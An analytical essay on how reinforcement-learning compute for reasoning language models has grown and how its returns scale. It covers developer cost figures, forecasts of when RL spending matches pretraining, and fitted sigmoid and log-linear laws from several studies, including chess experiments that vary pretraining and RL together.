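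R1-Zero, the experimental model that went straight from pretraining to RL, needed 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or some 101,000 GPU-hours, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, that is about $200,000. RL for the released R1 took about 80 more hours, and generating its supervised training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. All three together took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of what V3 took, and cost just under $300,000 at that rate.

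R1-Zero gained 62 points on the 2024 AIME with less than 4% as many GPU-hours as its base model took to train, a large gain for little money. The cost also falls within Amodei's range of $0.1 million to $1 million. He gave no data for those figures, and Josh You was unsure whether they described any real model.

Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 cost less than outsiders guessed. Josh You's May 2025 analysis used his colleague Ege Erdil's estimate that it took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, or 20% of V3's pretraining. Erdil assumed that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in its main run, so each attempt would have had to average nearly 380,000 tokens. The mathematics examples that DeepSeek later collected for supervised training averaged about 6,100 tokens.

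Two other open models had even smaller RL stages. Nvidia reported 140,000 GPU-hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of the Llama model it started from. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning for only 90 RL steps, each with 8 attempts at 64 problems. If each attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the RL stage generated 460 million tokens and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, under 0.01% of the pretraining compute.

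The Nvidia and Microsoft results are weaker evidence for a cheap start than they seem. Before RL, both companies had trained their models on written-out reasoning from other models, DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia and o3-mini for Microsoft. Those examples carried over much of what R1 and o3-mini had learned through RL, which DeepSeek and OpenAI had already paid for. R1-Zero had no such examples after pretraining, so it is the better test.

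OpenAI's results suggest that the first gains from RL may have been even cheaper. When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scored around 25%, compared with the 12% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o. Josh You thinks the axis almost certainly counts only RL compute, since a model trained with so little compute in total would be hopeless at AIME. If he is right, and o3's RL cost $10 million, the RL for that version of o1 would have cost about $1,000.

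All these sums cover only final runs, leaving out failed runs and the experiments used to find which problems and rewards work. The omitted spending can be large, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. By a projection that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while its RL runs were probably still small. The cheap-start premise holds for running a known recipe on a strong base model, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Nobody outside the companies knows what it cost to find the recipe.

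### When RL would catch up with pretraining

Josh You estimated how soon RL compute would approach the size of the whole training budget, at which point increasing it would no longer be cheap. He started from o3, which OpenAI released four months after o1 and said had used ten times o1's training compute. If developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every few months, he reasoned, it would reach the frontier of total training compute "perhaps within a year". After that it could grow no faster than the total, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

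His forecast can be reconstructed with simple arithmetic. RL compute that grows tenfold every four months grows a thousandfold a year, while compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 250 a year. He put the largest training runs at above 10²⁶ FLOP and R1's RL at about 6 × 10²³, a gap of roughly 170, which RL would close in 11 months. If R1's RL used 5% of V3's compute instead of 20%, the gap is closer to 670 and would take 14 months to close. A fourfold error in the starting point therefore moves the date by only three months, so the forecast is fairly robust, provided the tenfold steps continue.

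Josh You listed several reasons why RL could stall before it reached the frontier. Developers might run short of difficult problems with checkable answers, the skills might not carry over to less clearly defined work than mathematics and coding, and the cost of experiments might stay high. He also said that better data and algorithms, more than compute, might have driven most of the progress so far. If so, reasoning models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed.

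### What developers reported afterwards

The first test came two months later, when xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times more compute than before. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (The Information) that Grok 4 used ten times the RL compute of Grok 3.

If this is taken at face value, convergence happened well within the year Josh You gave for it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If half of that was RL, xAI spent about $250 million on it, over a thousand times the cost of R1-Zero's run. That is in the "hundreds of millions" that Amodei had said companies were working towards.

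But "pretraining scale" may describe the size of the cluster more than the total compute, and the people who launched the model made conflicting claims. According to R&D World, Elon Musk said that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. If RL had only matched a pretraining run of unchanged size, total compute would have about doubled, as in the table's step from 110 to 200. Musk's second tenfold increase makes sense if it refers to RL alone, or if xAI also enlarged pretraining. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, said that Grok 4 had ten times more RL compute than any rival model, but outsiders could not check this because the rivals had not published their figures.

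OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the much larger pretrained model that preceded it. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI explains the reversal with a rough example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new RL techniques, a model with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would perform as well overall, reducing the total cost from $202 million to $22 million.

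OpenAI could have used the savings to apply the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training data to do this, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You says he believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

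GPT-5 therefore shows a developer putting its next unit of compute into RL, as the cheap-start premise predicts. It doesn't show RL reaching the frontier of training compute, because GPT-5's total had dropped below that frontier. It also gives some support to Josh You's warning that data and experiments could limit RL before chips did.

The clearest disclosure in 2026 came from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding models. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than it had for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model, and spent more compute on post-training than on pretraining. Cursor later said that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and RL, between five and six times what went into the base model. The 85% includes further pretraining, so RL's share is smaller.

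Unlike OpenAI, Cursor started from a model that another company had already trained. It built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A company that gets its base model free has no large pretraining cost, so even the first tenfold increase in RL raises its total training cost almost tenfold. Cursor's high ratio doesn't mean that a company paying for its own pretraining would choose the same split. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, so that model will have a different budget.

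Cursor also needed more problems as it scaled. During RL, Composer began to get most of its training tasks right, and a model learns nothing from a problem it always solves. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Cursor selected and created harder tasks during the run, and used 25 times more synthetic tasks than for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. Scaling RL therefore also takes work to create problems, which a count of FLOP leaves out.

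Other 2026 figures are weaker evidence. Scale AI, which supplies training data to companies including Meta and Apple, told Kantrowitz (2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*) that more than half its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This figure covers one supplier's work and doesn't measure compute. The newsletter Signal to Noise, in *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*, reports that 80% of frontier training compute goes to post-training, four times as much as to pretraining. That number is secondhand and deserves little weight without a developer's own accounts to support it.

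Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because RL compute could not keep growing while total training compute shrank. That seems to have been right. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4.5 cost a little under $500 million. That is close to the low estimate for Astra, but a dollar probably bought more compute in 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", a phrase that leaves open how it divided the compute among them.

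Josh You's timing therefore looks about right, though the evidence is thin. One frontier developer claimed parity within two months and a smaller company reported passing it within nine, while OpenAI's split is still unknown. The slowdown in RL's growth after parity follows almost entirely from arithmetic, but the slowdown in capability that he thought might follow is harder to find. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but pretraining, RL and methods all changed at once, so the score can't be attributed to any one of them.

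### Steep returns and fast spending

Amodei's phrase about making big gains quickly runs together two quantities. One is the slope of the returns curve, and the other is how fast developers move along it:

points per year = points per tenfold of RL compute × tenfolds of RL compute per year

If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it goes through three tenfold increases a year. Fourfold growth a year is about 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. If each tenfold increase adds ten points, a developer gains 30 points a year in the catch-up phase, and 6 once RL takes up the whole budget and its compute grows fourfold a year. Progress slows by a factor of five, although the slope of the curve is still ten points per tenfold increase.

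The rapid improvement of reasoning models in 2024 and 2025 is therefore poor evidence that RL has a steep scaling curve, because a modest slope and a very fast increase in spending would also produce it. The philosopher Toby Ord reads OpenAI's charts in roughly that way, as showing fairly poor returns for each tenfold increase in RL compute, while Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats the data as too thin for strong conclusions. A slowdown would be just as ambiguous. If reasoning models improved more slowly after 2025, a forecaster might conclude that RL had reached the top of an S-curve, when the only change was that developers could no longer afford to increase spending as quickly.

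Better methods also make the RL curve harder to interpret. xAI said that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times more compute-efficient. If that is a true multiplier on the RL curve, and it comes on top of the tenfold increase in compute, effective RL compute for Grok 4 grew about sixtyfold. Suppose RL methods also improved at the fourfold yearly rate that Amodei guessed for training in general. If a developer's spending also grew fourfold a year, its effective compute would grow sixteenfold, or about 1.2 factors of ten. That would add 12 points a year in the example, twice the gain from spending alone. Methods might also change the slope itself. Epoch AI points to experiments at much smaller scales than o1's, in which one RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

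Epoch AI does address steepness itself in its analysis of GPT-5, claiming that once the new techniques existed, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At a ratio of 1 unit of RL to 100 units of pretraining, 2 more units of RL were therefore at least as useful as 200 more units of pretraining. This is hard to reconcile with treating RL as a fixed tenfold saving, as the $200 million example might suggest. If $2 million of post-training is worth a factor of 10 in pretraining, and tripling it is worth another factor of 3, then $6 million is worth a factor of 30. The factor grows with spending on RL, so it is not a constant multiplier, at least over that range.

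Taken literally, the claim can't hold for long. By the same rule, $200 million of post-training would be worth a thousandfold increase in pretraining. Epoch AI presents its numbers as a rough guide to the size of the savings. The curve must become less steep somewhere between a few million dollars and a few hundred million. Researchers can't find that point from timelines of model releases; they need training runs that vary the RL compute and keep the pretrained model fixed.

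## The measured shape of returns to reinforcement learning compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report a large set of such runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Working at Meta, they used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The training problems also stayed the same within a run. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each, and all their fits use the average pass rate (an estimate of pass@1) as the score.

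### The sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues describe the score R after C GPU-hours of RL with an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how sharply the curve climbs. The ratio of gain made to gain remaining is (C/C_mid)^B, so with B = 2, doubling compute quadruples that ratio.

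Their standard set-up, with 768 attempts in each training step, gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the model scored 25% before RL. At 10,000 GPU-hours, (C_mid/C)^B is 0.254^1.92, or 0.072. The model has then made 1/1.072, or 93%, of its possible 36-point gain, so it scores 58.6%. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of compute and for a run with 2,048 attempts per step, which had A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours.

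| RL compute (GPU-hours) | 768 attempts per step | 2,048 attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.1% | 25.7% |
| 3,000 | 45.8% | 29.0% |
| 10,000 | 58.6% | 43.3% |
| 30,000 | 60.7% | 58.5% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.6% |

In the standard set-up, going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds 28 points, and the next tenfold increase adds 2.4. The larger batch is 15 points behind the standard set-up at 10,000 GPU-hours and overtakes it at about 42,000. A researcher who compared the two at a small scale would pick the wrong batch size for a large run.

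Compute enters the formula only as the ratio C/C_mid, so a method that halves C_mid without changing A or B is a twofold multiplier on RL compute, though not on pretraining compute. A change in A or B is not a compute multiplier. B can also differ between tasks within a single run. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and programming together, B was 2.05 for the mathematics score and 1.09 for the programming score.

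The S-curve appears to start slowly on a logarithmic axis, but even a steady rise looks like a flat stretch followed by a climb on such an axis. The fits begin at about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because early training was erratic in the less stable set-ups. During that first pass the score rose fast, almost in proportion to compute. By the standard fit, the gain per GPU-hour peaks at around 1,400 GPU-hours and then falls, so each GPU-hour in the fitted range raised the score less than the one before it. This agrees with the cheap start that Amodei described.

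### How well early runs predicted later ones

To test the law, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first part of a run, extrapolated, and let the run continue. They fitted the standard set-up up to 8,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 16,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, they went from 16,000 to 45,000, and for their longest run, on the 8-billion-parameter model, from 50,000 to 100,000. Each time, the later scores closely followed the extrapolated curve. In the longest run, the fitted ceiling was 64.5%, and the score levelled off near 65%. Ceilings varied by at most 1.5 points across three repeats of the standard set-up, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

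The estimated ceiling depended on the formula. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. Fitted to the longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 74%. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to data from late in the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave ceilings between 64.5% and 65.5% for every range tested.

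These tests were fairly easy because the runs had made most of their gains before the extrapolation began. According to the fitted curves, the longest run had made 93% of its gain by then, and the other two about 90%. Doubling the compute from that point in the longest run should have added about two points. The extrapolations confirm that a curve that has nearly levelled off stays level, but they don't show that a researcher could forecast the ceiling from the steep part. The fitting procedure also allowed only ceilings between 45% and 80%, so it could not have returned the power law's 100%.

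The law also describes only runs that stay stable, because an S-curve cannot fit a score that falls. When Khatri and colleagues imitated DeepSeek's recipe, training broke down and the score fell after about 6,000 GPU-hours. By then, a growing share of attempts had hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

### What moved the ceiling and what moved the speed

The researchers first changed one thing at a time in a basic recipe, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, to find out which choices matter. The loss function, the rule that turns scores into parameter changes, made a large difference to the ceiling, and so did numerical precision. The chips that write the attempts and the chips that train on them run different software and calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the training algorithm depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Using 32-bit numbers for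 the last layer's calculations reduced the mismatch, and the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%.

They then combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL and undid one choice at a time, with 16,000 GPU-hours per run. All the ceilings fell within 2 points of each other, and the runs differed in speed. Going back to the older loss function, for instance, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling. The numerical fix no longer made much difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped the larger one.

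The abstract therefore lists most choices as affecting only efficiency, including how the algorithm averages over attempts, how it normalises their scores, and whether it drops problems that the model has mastered. But in the shorter runs, dropping mastered problems had raised the fitted ceiling. The abstract also lists the schedule for exchanging work between the chips that write attempts and the chips that train the model as affecting only efficiency, while an appendix includes it among the few choices that shift the ceiling. One likely reason for these conflicts is that the first set of runs was short. By the standard fit, a model has made only about 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, so a ceiling estimated from that point is partly a guess.

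Some changes did raise the ceiling in the long runs. Allowing attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 61% to 64.5% and moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. The larger batch had nearly the same effect, and both changes slowed the early gains. Starting from a larger pretrained model, Llama 4 Scout, raised the ceiling to 71%.

### The log-linear reading

Meta reported a different pattern with Muse Spark in April 2026. Its plots show pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rising log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Accuracy on problems outside the training set also rose smoothly, but Meta claims log-linear growth only for the training data. A score on training problems partly measures how well the model has learned those particular problems. The compute used per step also varies with the length of the attempts.

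Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also call their results log-linear, but they put both axes on a logarithmic scale. They trained 63 models with RL on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, starting from versions of the open Qwen2.5 model with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their measure is the error rate L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong, and their law is

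log L = −k log C + E,

where k and E are constants for a given model size. This is a power law in the error rate. Suppose k is 0.1 and the model starts with 60% of its answers wrong. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by 0.79, so it falls to 48%, 38% and 30%, and the score gains 12, 10 and 8 points. Plotted as Meta plotted its scores, the line would bend.

Tan and colleagues fitted the law to the early steps of a run and predicted the rest, and used models of up to 32 billion parameters to predict the 72-billion-parameter model. They report that the fits explain more than 99% of the variation. The law fitted Meta's Llama 3 models equally well, with different constants. They warn that these constants mean little outside their test, because scores on easy and hard mathematics benchmarks rose at different rates. They looked for a counterpart to the intrinsic performance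 that Hilton and colleagues used for video games and did not find one. The gains stayed mostly within mathematics. Programming and science scores barely moved, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

In Tan and colleagues' law the error rate tends to zero, so the predicted ceiling is always 100%. The power law wrongly predicted the same ceiling for Khatri and colleagues' longest run, which levelled off near 65%. The length of the runs probably explains the disagreement. With a batch size of 512, one pass through 50,000 problems takes about 100 steps, while Khatri and colleagues trained for 7,400. Tan and colleagues may have stopped before their curves flattened. They also sorted the training problems from easy to hard, which may itself affect the shape of a curve drawn from a single run.

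### Why the two laws look alike before saturation

Let x = ln(C/C_mid), the natural logarithm of compute relative to the midpoint. The sigmoid law becomes

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + e^(−Bx)).

Near the midpoint, where x is small, the fraction expands as

1/(1 + e^(−Bx)) ≈ 1/2 + Bx/4 − (Bx)³/48 + …

Keeping only the first-order term gives

R(C) ≈ (R₀ + A)/2 + (A − R₀)(B/4) ln(C/C_mid),

a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. The expansion has no squared term because the S-curve is steepest at its midpoint, so its slope hardly changes there.

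The line stays close to the curve over a wider range than the expansion might suggest. Between a quarter and three quarters of the total gain, a straight line through the two endpoints differs from the curve by at most 1% of that gain. In the worked example, this range covers a threefold increase in compute, and the difference is a third of a point, far less than the noise between repeated runs. Beyond this range, the two laws diverge quickly. At four times C_mid, the first-order line gives 67%, above the curve's 61% ceiling, while the curve gives 58.6%.

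Once a run has made a share q of its total gain, the slope is (A − R₀)·B·q(1 − q) for each increase in compute by a factor of e (about 2.7). That is 36% of the steepest slope at q = 0.9 and 8% at q = 0.98. A straight line in the data therefore suggests that a run is somewhere in the middle of its gain, but the line alone can't show how much gain remains.

### Running past the fitted range

We can distinguish the laws only by training beyond the data used to fit them, on runs that have not already levelled off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One run trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another trained on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and continued training to step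 350, nearly twice the compute. They also tested the models on outside benchmarks, whereas Khatri and colleagues had fitted their law only to held-out problems from the training set.

Up to step 200, the log-linear and sigmoid laws were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run with mathematics and programming began to level off, and the log-linear forecast for it became increasingly too high. The sigmoid forecast for that run was better on AIME, MATH500 (another set of mathematics problems), ACPBench (a planning test) and the average of the benchmarks. Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning, where scores moved erratically.

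The mixed run, which added programming problems, seems to have been further along its curve than the mathematics-only run. That would explain why its curve bent first, without the added problems having lowered its ceiling. At step 200 it scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, against 33.1% for the mathematics-only run, and its log-linear slope was steeper on all five benchmarks used for the fits. On AIME 2024 the slopes were about 22 and 13 points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. On MATH500, the fitted midpoint was 590 GPU-hours for the mixed run and 4,170 for the mathematics-only run. This evidence comes from only one model and two runs, so it doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

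Cheng and colleagues warn against reading the fitted ceilings as long-run limits, and their results support this warning. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they fitted the same scores twice and got a ceiling of 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in steps. For the mathematics-only run on MATH500, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value they allowed.

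Their slopes also depend on the unit of compute. The slopes per tenfold increase in steps were 1.3 to 1.5 times those per tenfold increase in GPU-hours, because attempts grew longer during training and later steps used more GPU-hours. Over the fitted range, ten times the steps therefore took roughly 20 to 30 times the GPU-hours. Meta's plots count steps, so they may make the returns to compute look better than they are. However, GPU-hours could grow quite differently with steps in Meta's training, because Meta penalised long thinking, which on some tests made Muse Spark's answers much shorter for part of the training.

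### A shift between strategies

To explain why two such simple formulas fit, Cheng and colleagues compared the model's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL. They sampled 16 attempts per question each time and used another language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. Before RL, the model used three strategies, and eight of its 16 attempts used binary search on a sorted list; after RL, all 16 used it. About one in eight attempts after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in the original 16, although the original model might have produced it in a larger sample.

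In their mathematical account, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let u be the probability that it picks a strategy that works for the problem. With a single training problem, and a negligible penalty for drifting from the original model, u changes during training at the rate

du/dt = c·[u(1 − u)]²,

where c is a constant. One factor of u(1 − u) arises because, as with the pen problem, the model learns only when successes and failures are mixed. The other factor arises because probabilities near 0 or 1 barely move when the parameters change. By this equation, going from 10% to 50% takes as long as going from 50% to 90%, and going from 90% to 99% takes seven times as long as either.

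This produces an S-shape, but its formula differs from the sigmoid law. Cheng and colleagues prove that both the sigmoid and the log-linear law approximate it over a limited range of u, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the range's width. The error also depends on where the range lies. They say in the main text that the error bounds stay below 1% for ranges up to 30 points wide, but in an appendix they give 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the log-linear law when u runs from 65% to 95%.

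The proofs make the strong assumptions that there is one training problem, that the model's skill at carrying out a strategy has stopped changing, and that what it learns helps on every test problem. They also use training time in place of compute. The theory gives a plausible mechanism for the shape and explains why a good fit over a short range is weak evidence for either law. It doesn't establish that real runs flatten because the model has finished shifting between strategies, since a real run may also improve the model's skill at carrying them out.

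### Ceilings that belong to the test or the set-up

A score capped at 100% cannot rise log-linearly forever. The mixed run's line on AIME 2024 starts at 46% at step 200 and climbs 22 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so it would pass 100% after about 290 times more compute. The line must flatten before then, regardless of how the model's ability is changing.

The bend can come from the mix of problems on the test. On any one problem, a model's success rate may go from near 0 to near 1 over a fairly short stretch of training. A benchmark score averages many such rises, so if they are spread evenly along the logarithmic axis, the score climbs in a nearly straight line. It flattens when few unsolved problems are left, though the same model would still be improving on a harder test.

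Converting scores to odds can separate this effect from a real slowdown. The odds of success, R/(1 − R), have no upper limit. If every tenfold increase in compute doubles the odds, a score of 50% rises to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. The gains shrink from 17 points to 13 and then 9, but the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each time. If the sigmoid law has a ceiling of A = 1 and a constant B, the score's upper bound accounts for all the flattening.

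The upper bound can't account for the plateaus at 61% and 65% in the runs of Khatri and colleagues, which left about a third of the problems unsolved. Their set-up offers other explanations. More compute meant more passes through the same 52,000 or so training problems, minus those the model had learned to solve at least 90% of the time. They added no harder problems, whereas Cursor selected and created harder tasks during its Composer 2.5 run. The plateau also changed while the pretrained model and training problems stayed the same. Without the 32-bit fix, the basic recipe plateaued at 52%, partly because of rounding error, which a developer might have mistaken for a limit of RL.

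*IsoCompute Playbook*, by Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026; a different Cheng), shows how several S-curves can combine. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours to vary how many attempts a model makes at each problem in a step, and fitted a separate S-curve for each number of attempts. The score rose quickly and levelled off early with few attempts, and rose for longer with more. The best score at each compute budget is the highest point on any of these curves, so it keeps rising after the first curve levels off. A researcher who had tried only a small number of attempts per problem would have mistaken one curve's plateau for the limit of the method.

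Raising the number of attempts from 512 to as many as 2,048 brought no further improvement in the experiments they used to trace the upper edge. They argue that this is expected when the pretrained model and the set of problems are fixed, and compare it with pretraining, where a bigger model needs more text. On this view, a developer that wants further gains from RL has to enlarge the problem set or the model along with the compute.

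An S-curve within one run is therefore good evidence that more compute will add little with that model, those problems and that recipe. It is much weaker evidence about what a developer could gain by changing all three. The experiments were also too small to show whether RL has a ceiling at the scale of Grok 4. Khatri and colleagues' largest run used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, on a much smaller model, and xAI's RL for Grok 4 probably used far more compute than either.

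## How pretraining changes the returns to reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues fitted their law to RL runs that each started from a fixed pretrained model, and they left a version that also covers pretraining compute to future work. Developers need that version because they can improve the pretrained model too. A better pretrained model might only start RL from a higher score, or it might also gain more from every tenfold increase in RL compute. In the second case, the amount of pretraining compute equivalent to a given amount of RL would depend on the size of the pretraining run.

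### Varying both stages with chess

Shen and colleagues measured both effects with language models that play chess. Varying pretraining and RL together would cost too much with frontier models, but a tiny chess model can still play reasonably, and a program can check its moves exactly. The training data was text versions of games people played on the website Lichess in 2022, with four tokens per move and a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of these games.

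In the SFT stage, each training example listed several ways the game could continue from a position and then gave the best one. The models learned to write out candidate lines before choosing a move, much as a reasoning model does in words. In the RL stage, they practiced on puzzles with a single correct sequence of moves, and received a reward of 1 for finding every move and 0 if they made any mistake. The RL training set had 62,300 puzzles, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each. The test set had 1,480 separate puzzles at five levels of difficulty.

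The RL experiments used models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. The researchers took models of each size that had been pretrained on different amounts of text, for a total of 36 combinations, and ran RL for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They counted 10N FLOP per token of RL for a model with N parameters. Generation and training account for 8N, and the other 2N is for running a reference copy of the model over every attempt, which their version of GRPO requires.

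### The joint law

Most of these runs ended well before the score levelled off. Shen and colleagues therefore used the straight-line approximation to the sigmoid law and let pretraining set both the height and the slope of the line:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP, so f(L) is the score after that much RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds g points.

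The researchers fitted the height as a function of the loss L, f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85·e^(−12.85L), and repeated the fit at other reference amounts of RL compute.

| Pretraining loss | Score after 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Points per tenfold of RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 17% | 24% | 3.8 |
| 0.45 | 32% | 43% | 5.4 |

The better-pretrained model starts ahead and gains faster, so its lead grows from 16 points to 19. Loss also predicted the score more reliably after a lot of RL than after a little. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and −0.99 at 10²⁰, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score. A curve fitted to predict the score from the loss explained 70% of the variation in scores before RL and 98% at 10²⁰ FLOP.

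A model pretrained on more games gains more from the same amount of RL. The slope g rises with the logarithms of both pretraining tokens and parameters, but more steeply with tokens. In refits that each left out one model size, a tenfold increase in tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the slope, while a tenfold increase in parameters added 0.4 to 1.4.

The law predicts well within the range of the experiments. When the researchers left out one run and predicted it from the rest, the typical error was 1 point if they knew the model's pretraining loss and 2 points if they had to predict the loss too. When they left out every run of the largest model, the error rose to 4.8 points, which they take as the best guide to the law's accuracy on larger models. The slope was harder to predict than the height. On the easiest puzzles, the link between tokens and slope did not hold because the larger models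 had almost reached their ceiling.

### Does the pattern hold outside chess?

Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web text. They saved 14 versions along the way, from 10 billion tokens to 200 billion, and trained each with the same supervised fine-tuning and up to 3,000 steps of RL on 24,900 mathematics problems. The versions with more pretraining improved faster during RL and scored higher after it. As in chess, the rate of improvement rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

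Every version had the same number of parameters, so loss and token count changed together. Unlike the chess experiments, the mathematics experiment therefore can't show that the height follows the loss while the slope follows mainly the token count. It supports the direction of both effects in ordinary language, and the researchers call it a qualitative case study.

They are also cautious about the chess numbers. Chess has a small vocabulary and exact checks, and playing it takes no general knowledge of the world. Their largest model had 1 billion parameters, and the trends may differ at larger scale. They say their constants describe a controlled setting and are not predictions for language models. Their pretraining fits give a reason for caution. The part of the loss that more text can remove shrank much faster in chess, with an exponent of 0.68, than in language, where Hoffmann and colleagues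 found an exponent of about 0.28.

The claim that tokens matter more than parameters has partial support from *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL on checkpoints saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, although some repeat runs from such early checkpoints did not improve.

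Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to make RL more effective on harder competition problems. A model with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens, scored higher both before and after RL, but RL added no more points than it had to the smaller model. Adding 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining made the gain from RL much larger. Because they trained until scores stopped improving, their gains reflect how much RL can improve a model in total, while the chess slopes describe how fast it improves.

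Their result also complicates the use of token counts in the joint law. The models in the chess experiments were pretrained only on text about chess. For a general language model, T may need to count only text relevant to the task, in which case two pretraining runs with equal compute could give different returns to RL.

### A larger base model and a sixth of the RL compute

Khatri and colleagues made a comparison much closer to commercial scale. Their larger model, Llama 4 Scout, uses only part of its network for each token. It passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best score with a sixth as many GPU-hours of RL. A stronger pretrained model can therefore replace a lot of RL.

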